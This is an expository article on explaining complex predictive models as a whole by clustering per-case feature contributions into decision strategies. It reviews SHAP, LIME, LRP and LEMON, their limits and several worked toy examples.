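# Explaining a complex predictive model as a whole by mapping its decision strategies

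## Why explaining single predictions does not explain a model

A predictive model is a mathematical function, learned from past cases, that turns recorded facts about a new case into a prediction. Insurers use such models to accept applications automatically, doctors to estimate how likely a patient is to fall ill, and engineers to estimate the strength of a concrete mix from its ingredients. Many of the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow, and explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make their behaviour understandable. Most of its methods explain one prediction at a time. A smaller line of work tries to explain the whole model by finding groups of cases that the model treats alike.

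In their review of the field, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) write a model as a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a single number, the score. The inputs are features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or the amount of cement in a concrete mix. To choose between two classes, such as healthy and ill, the user compares the score with a threshold.

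### Models that nobody can read

Some models are small enough to read directly. A decision tree, for example, is a chart of yes-or-no tests on feature values. Each answer leads either to another test or to an end point, called a leaf, which holds the prediction for every case that reaches it.

A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of many such trees. Training builds the trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones, as Lin and Fukuyama (2025) describe in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a boosted ensemble on the health records of 14,407 Americans to predict their risk of death over about twenty years. The model used 79 features and had 6,765 trees, each up to four tests deep. One person's path through one tree can be followed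 in a few seconds, but the prediction is the sum of 6,765 such paths. Because the training settings let each tree change the total only very slightly, no single path explains the prediction.

Neural networks are opaque in another way. A network passes the features through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Every weight can be inspected, but after the first layer the weights apply to intermediate quantities rather than to features such as age or blood pressure. Samek and colleagues add that some units become active for only a few cases and others for far more, so a prediction combines effects specific to a few cases with effects shared by many.

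### Local and global explanations

A local explanation describes why a model made one particular prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all the cases people use it for. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) make the same distinction in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, after comparing more than 50 surveys of the field.

The local explanations relevant here list each feature's contribution to one prediction, a signed number that measures how much the feature raised or lowered it. Most methods compute a contribution by working out how the output would change without that feature. In an example from Samek and colleagues, a small neural network predicted low strength for a sample of concrete. Too little cement and a below-average age lowered the prediction, while a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offset them.

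A local explanation, which explains a single prediction, is useful to someone who has to act on that prediction. In *RATE-Analytics*, Collaris, Pechenizkiy and van Wijk (2024) worked with data scientists at the Dutch insurer Achmea and found local explanations particularly suited to supporting a decision or justifying it to a customer. They recommend a global view of the model for finding out what is wrong with it and improving it.

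Someone who reads local explanations to understand a model as a whole can miss strategies that the model rarely uses. If a model handles 1% of cases in some peculiar way, a person who reads 50 explanations picked at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of those cases, and has to read about 300 to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, the reader has to notice that the peculiar case is unusual among hundreds of others that each differ a little. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe a similar problem in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. They had inspected explanations from an image classifier by hand, across all 20 object classes of a standard photo collection, and had missed that the classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the edges of the pictures. They found the flaw only when they used a program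 to group the explanations.

### When the important features change from case to case

For one kind of model the problem hardly arises. A linear model has the form

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where b is a constant and each feature has one weight, the same for every case. If the weight on age is 0.3, an extra year adds 0.3 to the score of a healthy twenty-year-old and to that of a sick eighty-year-old. The contribution of age still differs between the two, since their ages differ, but the rule behind it does not. The list of weights is therefore already a global explanation.

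Nonlinear models have no such list. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of iris flowers, where the task is to tell one species from two others. Their linear model relies on sepal width for every flower, while the nonlinear one relies on different combinations of sepal width and length for different flowers. In photographs of ships, the most informative part may be the wheelhouse in one picture and the sails or the bow in another. In the mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues, a systolic blood pressure of 180 likewise adds more to the predicted risk for people who develop it early in life than for those who develop it late.

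A small artificial model makes the point exactly. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, define a function of six features in which the sixth acts as a switch:

- if x₆ ≤ 0, then f(x) = x₁ + x₂
- if x₆ > 0, then f(x) = x₃ + x₄

The fifth feature has no effect. A local explanation of a case with negative x₆ should mention x₁ and x₂. This explanation would be correct for that case but badly wrong for the model as a whole, because the other formula applies to half of all cases.

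### What an average ranking hides

The most common global summary is a ranking of features by average importance. The analyst measures how much each feature matters to each prediction, ignores the sign, averages over all cases and sorts the features. This goes wrong for the switch model, as the averages below show. Amoukou and Brunel let every feature vary evenly and independently between −1 and 1, and measure a feature's importance as the squared change in the prediction when that feature is unknown. The first two rows give the average importance they derive for each half of the cases, and the last row averages the two halves.

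| Cases | x₁ and x₂ (each) | x₃ and x₄ (each) | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₆ ≤ 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x₆ > 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| All | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |

The last row does not describe how the model treats any single case. Someone who saw only that row would conclude that the model always relies on x₆ and uses each of the first four features a little.

Lin and Fukuyama produced the same effect with a trained model. They generated 1,500 cases with ten features and three classes, designed so that the first two features largely determine the class. Cases where both are positive mostly fall into one class, and cases where both are negative mostly fall into another. The third class contains the cases where the signs differ, so a case can belong to it for two opposite reasons, either because the first feature is positive and the second negative or the reverse. A boosted ensemble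 predicted the classes with 90% accuracy. The average ranking correctly put the two features at the top but did not show these two routes into the third class. When Lin and Fukuyama grouped the cases by their contributions, they found four groups, two of which were the opposite routes.

Averages also hide rare effects. In the mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues found medical measurements that had low average importance but were extremely important for a few people, whose values lay far outside the normal range. They recommend a richer plot, with one row per feature and one dot per person, which shows these rare large effects and their direction. But each feature still has its own row, so the plot does not show which contributions occur together in the same person. That is how the two routes in Lin and Fukuyama's data differ. Averaging loses even more for images. When Lapuschkin and colleagues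 averaged the explanations of many ship pictures, only the centre of the image remained.

### What a single imitation hides

The other common summary is a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the complex one. The analyst runs the complex model on many cases and fits, say, a decision tree to its predictions instead of the true outcomes. The tree is easy to read only if it is small, but smaller trees tend to have lower fidelity, meaning they agree less closely with the complex model.

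Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, show the trade-off on a toy problem, where a tree with seven leaves agreed with the complex model on 92% of a dense grid of points. That figure doesn't show where the other 8% lies. If the complex model handles 5% of its cases in a special way, a surrogate can reach 92% agreement and still miss this entirely. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the same danger, that a surrogate for the whole domain can smooth away distinct regimes.

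One remedy is a tree large enough to agree everywhere. Vidal and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, measured how large such a tree must be for small random forests, which are ensembles whose trees vote on the answer. Each forest had ten trees of at most eight leaves each, or about 51 leaves in all. The smallest single tree that reproduced such a forest exactly had 227 leaves on average over six datasets, with a range from 12 to 890. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

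Vidal and Schiffer also report a result that favors surrogates. Much of the exact trees' size came from branches for combinations of feature values that never occurred in the training data, such as a pregnant man. Cutting those branches from another set of exact trees, built for minimum depth, left about 33 leaves on average, with almost no change in accuracy. However, a pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest, and 33 separate rules are still a lot to keep in mind. It is also unclear how far the result applies to a model like the mortality model, which has several hundred times as many trees. A recent alternative is to offer several representative trees for one forest. Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* that fidelity generally improves with more trees, but more trees also take longer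 to read.

The work of Poyiadzi and colleagues offers a more promising lead. A surrogate of a given size is more faithful when it covers only a limited region of cases. If an analyst could first divide the cases into groups whose members the model treats alike, a short description of each group might be both readable and accurate.

### The mapping idea and its five premises

Clustering can find such groups by automatically sorting cases so that the members of each group resemble one another more than they resemble other cases. The analyst supplies a measure of similarity but does not have to define the groups in advance.

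Collaris and van Wijk (2022) hold that explanations of single predictions are not enough to understand a model as a whole. Their system, *StrategyAtlas*, which they tried out at a large insurance company, lets an analyst look at all of these explanations at once. For each case, it computes the contributions of all features, which form the case's contribution vector. A projection method then places the cases as dots on a plane so that cases with similar contribution vectors lie close together where possible. The analyst interprets each separate group of dots as a decision strategy, a distinct way in which the model treats some of its cases. Heat maps, density plots and small decision trees help the analyst establish which cases belong to a group, how the model treats them and whether that treatment is justified.

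The claim that such a map explains the whole model rests on five premises:

1. The contributions report how the model treats a case.
2. The projection preserves the similarities between contribution vectors.
3. The groups that the analyst sees are real.
4. The descriptions of the groups are accurate.
5. A person can judge from those descriptions whether a strategy is valid.

If any of these is false, the conclusion fails. A faithful projection cannot correct contributions that inaccurately describe the model, and a real group is of little use to an analyst who has the wrong description of it.

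The contributions themselves may be unreliable. Amoukou and Brunel tested Shapley values, the basis of the widely used SHAP method, on the switch model, where the right answer is known. Shapley values identified only 41% of the features used for a case, while a plain average ranking, which is the same for every case, identified 50%. Shapley values make these errors because their calculation also includes situations where x₆ is unknown, so the formula that does not apply to a case affects its explanation. However, Lin and Fukuyama obtained their four groups from SHAP contributions. It seems that contributions can be partly wrong about individual cases and still separate the cases that a model treats differently, at least in simple settings.

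The fifth premise depends more on the analyst than on the software. The standard example of what can go wrong is a Clever Hans strategy, which gives right answers by using a cue that merely happens to go with the right answer in the data. It is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to small, unintended movements of the people who asked the questions. Lapuschkin and colleagues found such a strategy in a classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag printed on many of the horse photographs. Anyone who sees the tag knows that it has nothing to do with horses, but in a table of insurance data, a cue of the same kind can look like any other column.

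## What is put on the map: the contribution of each feature

Every dot on a strategy map stands for the contribution vector of one case x, written φ(x) = (φ₁, …, φ_d). Many methods compute the contributions so that they obey a sum rule:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f₀

The baseline prediction f₀ is usually the model's average prediction over a set of background cases. If a model predicts a 10% risk of illness on average and 25% for one patient, the contributions of that patient's features must add up to 15 percentage points. Researchers call this property completeness or efficiency. It determines the total but not how the total is divided among the features.

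In a linear model, each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, φ_j = w_j(x_j − m_j), and the contributions add up to exactly f(x) − f₀. If age has a weight of 0.3 and an average of 50, being 70 adds 6 to the score. For nonlinear models, each method needs a substitute for the weights.

### LIME: a linear imitation near one case

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a small linear model around each case. It generates synthetic cases z, runs the complex model on them, and gives more weight to those close to x. For a table of numbers, it then chooses the constant b and the coefficients w that minimise

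Σ_z π_x(z) · (f(z) − b − w₁z₁ − … − w_d z_d)²

The weight π_x(z) falls with the distance between z and x, and a setting called the kernel width determines how quickly. The original method also penalises linear models that use many features.

The coefficients are slopes, which describe how fast the prediction changes near the case, not how far each feature has moved it from a baseline. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that they need not obey the sum rule, because the constant b can absorb a change in the overall level of the prediction. In a linear model, all cases have the same slopes, so a map of slopes would put them all at one point, while a map of contributions would spread them out by their feature values. Multiplying each slope by x_j − m_j gives approximate contributions.

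### Shapley values: averaging over what is known

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the features are the team. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in a set S are known. The contribution of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. In other words, reveal the features one by one in random order, note how much the expected prediction changes when i appears, and average over all orders. The changes along any one order add up to f(x) − f₀, so the contributions do too.

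For the switch model of the previous section, the formula can be worked out by hand. When x₆ ≤ 0, the prediction is x₁ + x₂, and the Shapley values of the six features are, in order, ¾x₁, ¾x₂, ¼x₃, ¼x₄, 0 and ¼(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄). The third and fourth features receive contributions because each comes before the switch in half of the orders. When x₆ > 0, the coefficients are ¼ for the first two features and ¾ for the third and fourth. The two halves of the cases therefore still differ in which pair tends to have the large contributions, although cases whose first four values are all near zero have similar Shapley values under either formula.

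An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2^d sets. That is 4,096 sets for 12 features, but about 6 × 10²³ for the 79 features of the mortality model. KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, evaluates a sample of sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the weight of each set as

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

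where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Sets with very few or nearly all of the features count most, since they show most clearly what a single feature does. For tree ensembles, a separate algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to avoid listing the sets.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works on neural networks, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to find the classifier that relied on a source tag to recognise horses. It starts with the network's score and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the input. A unit k with relevance R_k divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each sent forward:

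R_j = Σ_k [ a_j w_jk / Σ_i a_i w_ik ] · R_k

Here a_j is the output of unit j and w_jk is the weight on its connection to k. If two units send 8 and −2 to a unit whose relevance is 6, they receive relevances of 8 and −2 from it. The shares add up to one, so every layer has the same total relevance, down to the input features, whose relevances add up to f(x). This conservation rule amounts to the sum rule with a baseline of zero. In practice, users add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, and the rule then holds only approximately.

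Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that, in a common type of network without constant terms, LRP gives the same result as multiplying each feature's value by its slope. For such a network, LRP's contributions therefore resemble those calculated from LIME's slopes, with zero in place of the average.

### Contributions compared with what?

The choice of baseline affects every contribution, but not always the map. If the effects of the features simply add up, a new baseline shifts all contribution vectors by the same amount, so the distances between them do not change. When features interact, the distances can change. For example, if f(x) = x₁x₂, the cases (1, 3) and (3, 1) both have a prediction of 3. Relative to a baseline case of (0, 0), the Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5) for both, so the dots coincide. Relative to (1, 1), they are (0, 2) for the first case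 and (2, 0) for the second, so the dots lie well apart. Both results are correct, because the first explains why the prediction is 3 rather than 0, and the second why it is 3 rather than 1.

This is a problem for the method because strategies appear where a model combines features. An analyst can at least recompute the map with a second sensible baseline and check which groups remain.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight definitions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in the unknown features. Filling them in from real background cases or from each column separately gave similar results, but setting them to zero gave different ones. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, no definition made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation. Several made the reviewers more confident, so a user's confidence in an explanation is poor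 evidence that its method of filling in unknown features was a good choice.

### Correlated features

When features are correlated, Shapley values can depend on how the unknown features are filled in. The marginal version ignores the known features when filling in the unknown ones, so it may give a tall adult the weight of a toddler. The conditional version uses only values that plausibly occur together with the known ones. Both versions give the same result when the features are independent.

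Conditional values can credit features that the model does not use, which is a serious drawback for a strategy map. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves this for duplicated columns. If a table holds the same quantity in four columns and the model uses only one, each column receives a quarter of the contribution. The duplication would also distort the map by halving the straight-line distance that this quantity creates between two cases.

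Marginal values give the whole contribution to the column that the model uses, so they are better for finding out how a model treats its cases. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use them by default. But marginal values depend on the model's output for impossible combinations of feature values, and its training provided no information about these. Ademi and Noppel (2026) raise the same objection to LIME, whose synthetic cases can also fall outside the data.

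Correlation causes a different problem after retraining. If two features carry nearly the same information, the new model may rely on either one by chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that with such features no importance ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties, and they checked the proof by computer. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the contributions of 25 or more retrained models removed most of the instability but left similar features tied. The theorem is about rankings for a whole model, and it does not mean that contributions misdescribe the model they come from. But a strategy map may be out of date after retraining, even if the accuracy has not changed.

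### When methods disagree about the same prediction

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods, and 84% had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images. Their measures included how many of the top features two methods share, whether those features have the same rank and sign, and how well the full rankings correlate.

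For a neural network that predicted whether defendants were at high risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposed rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when the features were large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But two methods that work on single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on, in 86% of the answers the practitioners either applied an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

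Sarpong and Commey reply that asking which method is right usually makes no sense, because the methods compute different quantities. The data of Krishna and colleagues partly support this. On the tabular data, the plain slope agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the case. Slope times value agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, which measures the change from a baseline. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. A feature with a steep slope whose value equals the baseline should rank high by slope and low by change from the baseline.

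This reply gives an analyst a reason to choose contributions over slopes, but it leaves open which baseline to use and how to treat correlated features. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more. That may be useful for someone building a new model, but it does not help to explain an existing one, and two methods can agree and both be wrong.

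### What contributions cannot tell

A feature's contribution can be positive even when increasing the feature would lower the prediction. If the model has only one feature, for example, the sum rule makes its contribution equal to f(x) − f₀, which is positive whenever the prediction is above the baseline, regardless of the slope of f at x.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalized this observation in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers every method, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, that obeys the sum rule and explains each function separately when the model is a sum of one-feature functions. A user might rely on the contributions to judge whether a prediction responds to small changes in a feature. If the model could be any moderately flexible function, such as a neural network, the guaranteed rates of correct "yes" and correct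 "no" answers add up to at most one, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the researchers also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on almost every task. LIME and plain slopes did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets. Linear models are an exception because every method recovers their behaviour exactly. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) likewise finds, in a test on a group of similarly accurate models, that neither LIME nor SHAP fully captures whether predictions rise or fall when a feature changes.

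A strategy map needs contributions only to be similar for cases that the model treats alike, not to answer such questions. The result still limits what an analyst can conclude from a group of cases on the map. Suppose a model predicts a higher risk for body temperatures both below and above normal. A patient at 34 °C and one at 40 °C can have identical contributions and share a spot on the map, although a rise in temperature would lower the first patient's predicted risk and raise the second's.

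Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a feature's effect directly, by changing the feature and running the model again. For ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, they show that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and over 90% success. Each of Patel's KernelSHAP explanations took more runs than that, 60,000. An analyst could easily run such a check on a few cases from each group on the map.

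### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

LIME and KernelSHAP both run the model on synthetic cases, many of which look nothing like real ones. Slack and colleagues exploited this in an attack that Patel summarises. A dishonest developer can build a model that first checks whether a case looks real, then bases its prediction on race if it does and on a harmless feature if it doesn't. Every real person gets the discriminatory prediction, but the explanations attribute it to the harmless feature. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) uses the same set-up, with models that base predictions on race or gender, to test a newer explanation method. Sarpong and Commey list further attacks that can produce almost any explanation while barely changing the prediction.

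A strategy map built from such explanations would not reveal the discrimination. This matters most when an outside auditor has to rely on the developer's explanations. Sabotage is less of a concern when an insurer examines its own model, but even without sabotage, the model's behaviour on impossible cases can distort the feature contributions.

Ordinary data preparation can also change feature contributions. Patel trained a random forest to predict which Americans earn more than $50,000, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band and left the forest unchanged. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of 120 people. For 45% to 94% of the 120 people, the class stayed the same but the SHAP contribution of age changed by more than it normally would between reruns of the method.

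Patel proves that SHAP gives exactly this result for the same forest when it receives the rounded ages, so the contributions reflected a real change in the input, not an error in SHAP. The shifts were modest, with a median of about 5% of the total size of a person's contributions under the coarsest bands, and the order of the features barely changed. But a projection typically uses the sizes of contributions and not just their order, so shifts that go unnoticed in a list of the top three features can still move dots on a map.

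### The cost of explaining every case

With 12 features, KernelSHAP took Patel about 2.5 seconds per case. At that speed, computing the contributions for a strategy map of 100,000 insurance policies would take almost three days on one machine.

TreeSHAP is much faster but works only on tree models. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds LIME slower and less stable than TreeSHAP. For other models, one shortcut is to train a second network that outputs all contributions in a single step. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained such networks, which recovered on average 84% of the top three features for marginal Shapley values but only 72% for conditional ones.

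### LEMON: sampling where the case is

Wasting fewer of the synthetic cases also saves time. For tables, LIME draws them around the average of the training data, wherever the case to be explained lies, and relies on the weights to pick out the relevant ones. This works only when there are few features. If the features are independent and follow bell curves, 39% of the synthetic cases fall within one standard deviation of a perfectly average case when there are two features, but only about one in four million does when there are 15. An unusual case has even fewer neighbours. LIME then fits its linear model almost entirely to distant points.

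LEMON, which Collaris and colleagues developed alongside their strategy maps, draws the samples around the case itself:

1. Draw d random numbers from a bell curve and scale them to a list s of length one. This gives a random direction, with all directions equally likely.
2. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and find the radius r for which F(r) = u, where F(r) = ∫₀^r K(t) t^(d−1) dt / ∫₀^R K(t) t^(d−1) dt.
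3. Run the complex model on the point z = x + r·s.
4. After many repetitions, fit a linear model to the results, with no need for weights.

K(t) is the weight given to points at distance t, and R is the largest distance allowed. The factor t^(d−1) accounts for the sphere having more volume at larger distances. If K is constant, the radius is R·u^(1/d) and the points fill the sphere evenly. When K is a bell curve, their distribution almost exactly matches LIME's weighting.

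The developers first tried both methods on artificial models whose best local explanation was known. LIME's explanations became clearly unreliable at 10 to 20 features, while LEMON's stayed close to the right answer. In one test, only the first of 15 features mattered, but LIME gave sizeable coefficients to many of the others. On three real datasets, with three kinds of model and six kernel widths, LEMON's error was on average 50.8% lower than LIME's. The error is the typical gap between the linear model's predictions and the complex model's at 50,000 new points near the case.

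Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, repeated the comparison on five datasets and found an average reduction of 47%. They also combined LEMON's sampling with a model made of bent lines and called the result HF-LIME. They measured these errors for a random forest at a kernel width of 0.5:

| Dataset | Features | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 9 | 0.112 | 0.064 | 0.036 |
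| Liver | 11 | 0.122 | 0.088 | 0.060 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.185 | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| Credit | 15 | 0.205 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
| Breast cancer | 32 | 0.171 | 0.057 | 0.024 |

LEMON's advantage is largest for the dataset with the most features, as expected from the argument about empty neighbourhoods. It is much smaller in some other settings, such as the diabetes data with a kernel width of 1.0, where LEMON reduced the error by only 8% to 16%. The averages are only a rough guide to the benefit in practice, because they include very wide kernels, for which most test points lie far outside the real data.

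The last column shows that poor sampling was only part of LIME's problem. Across all settings, HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's, because a straight line cannot follow a curved model however well the points are placed. LEMON's sphere also ignores correlations between features, so it still produces impossible cases. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes several variants of LIME that avoid this by learning the data's distribution and sampling from it.

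Collaris and colleagues write that LEMON significantly speeds up the computation of strategy maps, but give no figure. It is faster because it needs fewer runs of the complex model to reach a given accuracy, so the speedup should be greatest for slow models with many features.

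## What counts as a decision strategy

With a contribution vector for every case, an analyst can start looking for groups of cases. It is less clear what the cases in a group must have in common for the group to reveal a decision strategy, and the term does not mean the same thing in all the papers that introduced the idea.

### Distinct treatment or recurring pattern

Collaris and van Wijk look for groups of cases that the model treats distinctly. *With self-learning models, prediction can be explained*, a news article from Eindhoven University of Technology, describes such a group more plainly as people for whom the model uses roughly the same features. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead look for patterns that recur across relevance maps, which are images showing how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Their method, SpRAy, groups these maps automatically.

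Nobody can directly observe whether a complex model treats groups of inputs differently, but a program can search the explanations of its predictions for recurring patterns. In easy cases, these patterns reveal the different treatment. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a classifier of coloured digits for which SpRAy produced two separate groups, one where the classifier relied on the digit's colour and one where it relied on the shape.

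But a model can produce two patterns even when it treats every case the same way. Suppose all customers are either 20 or 80, their average age is 50, and a linear model gives age a weight of 0.3. Relative to the average, age contributes −9 to the prediction for the younger customers and +9 for the older ones, so they form two groups although the model applies one formula to everyone. Something similar may have happened with the horse photographs of Lapuschkin and colleagues, who list using a source tag in upright pictures and using a source tag in wide pictures as two of their four strategies.

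A treatment can also leave no recurring pattern in the contribution vectors. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) trained three kinds of model to recognise handwritten digits. The most accurate was a neural network that was right 98% of the time, but its contribution vectors separated only the digits 5, 7, 8 and 9 and left the other six in one mass. Lin and Fukuyama attribute this to the network detecting strokes wherever they occur, so that the same stroke in two images involves different pixels.

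The safest definition of a strategy is a distinct way of treating a group of cases, which the analyst infers from similar contribution vectors. This similarity is evidence of a strategy, but it can be misleading.

### What a strategy is not

A model can use several strategies for the same class. Lin and Fukuyama also trained a boosted ensemble to sort people into cognitively normal, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's patients. The contribution vectors fell into eight groups, two of them of Alzheimer's patients. In one, a short test of memory and language contributed an average of 0.84 to the Alzheimer's score, and a dementia rating from interviews contributed 0.58. In the other, the averages were 0.31 and 0.97. Lin and Fukuyama suggest that the two groups might benefit from different treatments. This does not follow from the contributions alone, because they describe how the model arrived at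 its score, and the same disease could produce both patterns.

Cases with the same strategy need not have similar inputs either. In an example from TU/e, two groups that are clearly separate on the strategy map are thoroughly mixed on the data map. Lin and Fukuyama's artificial dataset is an extreme case. They drew every feature evenly from the same range, so the inputs form no groups, but the contributions still form four groups.

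Errors are a poor guide to a model's strategies because a model can be wrong about two cases for different reasons, and the same strategy can succeed in one case and fail in another. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that relevance maps can distinguish models whose predictions look the same, while comparing which cases the models get right cannot. An apparent error may also come from the data rather than the model. *Cluster Paths* (2025), which groups images by the route they take through a neural network, found disagreements with some portraits' labels that suggested the pictures were mislabelled or ambiguous.

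Unlike a written rule, such as "reject applicants over 60 who smoke", a strategy cluster has no exact conditions. Its members only resemble one another, and someone still has to find conditions that describe them. In work on game-playing programs, "strategy" instead means a course of action over time. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) groups sequences of actions and describes each group with a logical formula.

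The computation inside the model is different again. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) studies circuits, which are parts of a network that still produce a behaviour when researchers disable the rest. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, such as addition and remembering which object is in which box. They then tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. So a model can perform what looks like one task through more than one mechanism.

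Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function through different mechanisms have identical Shapley values for every case. LRP also uses the network's weights, so its contributions may differ between the two.

### Eight cases and two rules

A very small model shows how much depends on the measure of similarity. Let s, a and b be independent features that equal 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs a when s = 1 and b when s = 0:

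f(s, a, b) = s·a + (1 − s)·b

The model's average output is ½. It applies one of two rules, depending on s, and only eight cases are possible, so an analyst who groups the cases by how the model treats them should presumably separate s = 1 from s = 0.

To find the Shapley values, measure each feature from its average, so that s′ = s − ½, a′ = a − ½ and b′ = b − ½. Multiplying out gives

f = ½ + ½a′ + ½b′ + s′a′ − s′b′

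While a feature is unknown, its expected deviation from the average is zero. The term ½a′ therefore enters the expected prediction as soon as a becomes known, but the product s′a′ enters only when both s and a are known. Each of the two comes later in half of all orders, so they share the product equally. The contributions are

φ_s = ½s′(a′ − b′)

φ_a = ½a′(1 + s′)

φ_b = ½b′(1 − s′)

| s, a, b | Output | φ_s | φ_a | φ_b |
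|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 |

The contribution vector of the case 1,1,1 is 0.354 away from that of 1,1,0, which follows the same rule, and also 0.354 away from that of 0,1,1, which follows the other rule. By this measure, the case is equally similar to both.

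The result is clearer across the full set of cases. The variance of the eight vectors, meaning their average squared distance from their common mean, is 0.1875. A split into two groups accounts for the part of this variance that disappears when each vector's distance is measured from its own group's mean. Splitting the cases by outcome accounts for 46% of the variance, and splitting them by rule accounts for 0%. Each case has a counterpart that follows the same rule but has a and b reversed and exactly opposite contributions, so both rules have the same mean vector, (0, 0, 0).

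The outcome matters so much because the sum rule makes the contributions add up to +½ when the output is 1 and to −½ when it is 0. This places the two outcomes on parallel planes, at least 0.577 apart.

Taking absolute values reverses the result. The split by rule then accounts for 67% of the variance and the split by outcome for 0%. The remaining third depends on whether a and b are equal, since the contribution of s is zero when they are equal and 0.25 in size when they are not.

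### Signed, absolute and normalised contributions

*Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (Moradi, 2025) discusses the same choice for the related problem of grouping features that act together. Signed contributions show whether features reinforce or oppose each other, while absolute values show only that they matter at the same time. Moradi also describes two ways to normalise contributions. One divides each case's contributions by the sum of their absolute values, so that a few cases with large contributions don't dominate. The other divides each feature's contributions by the square root of the sum of their squares across all cases.

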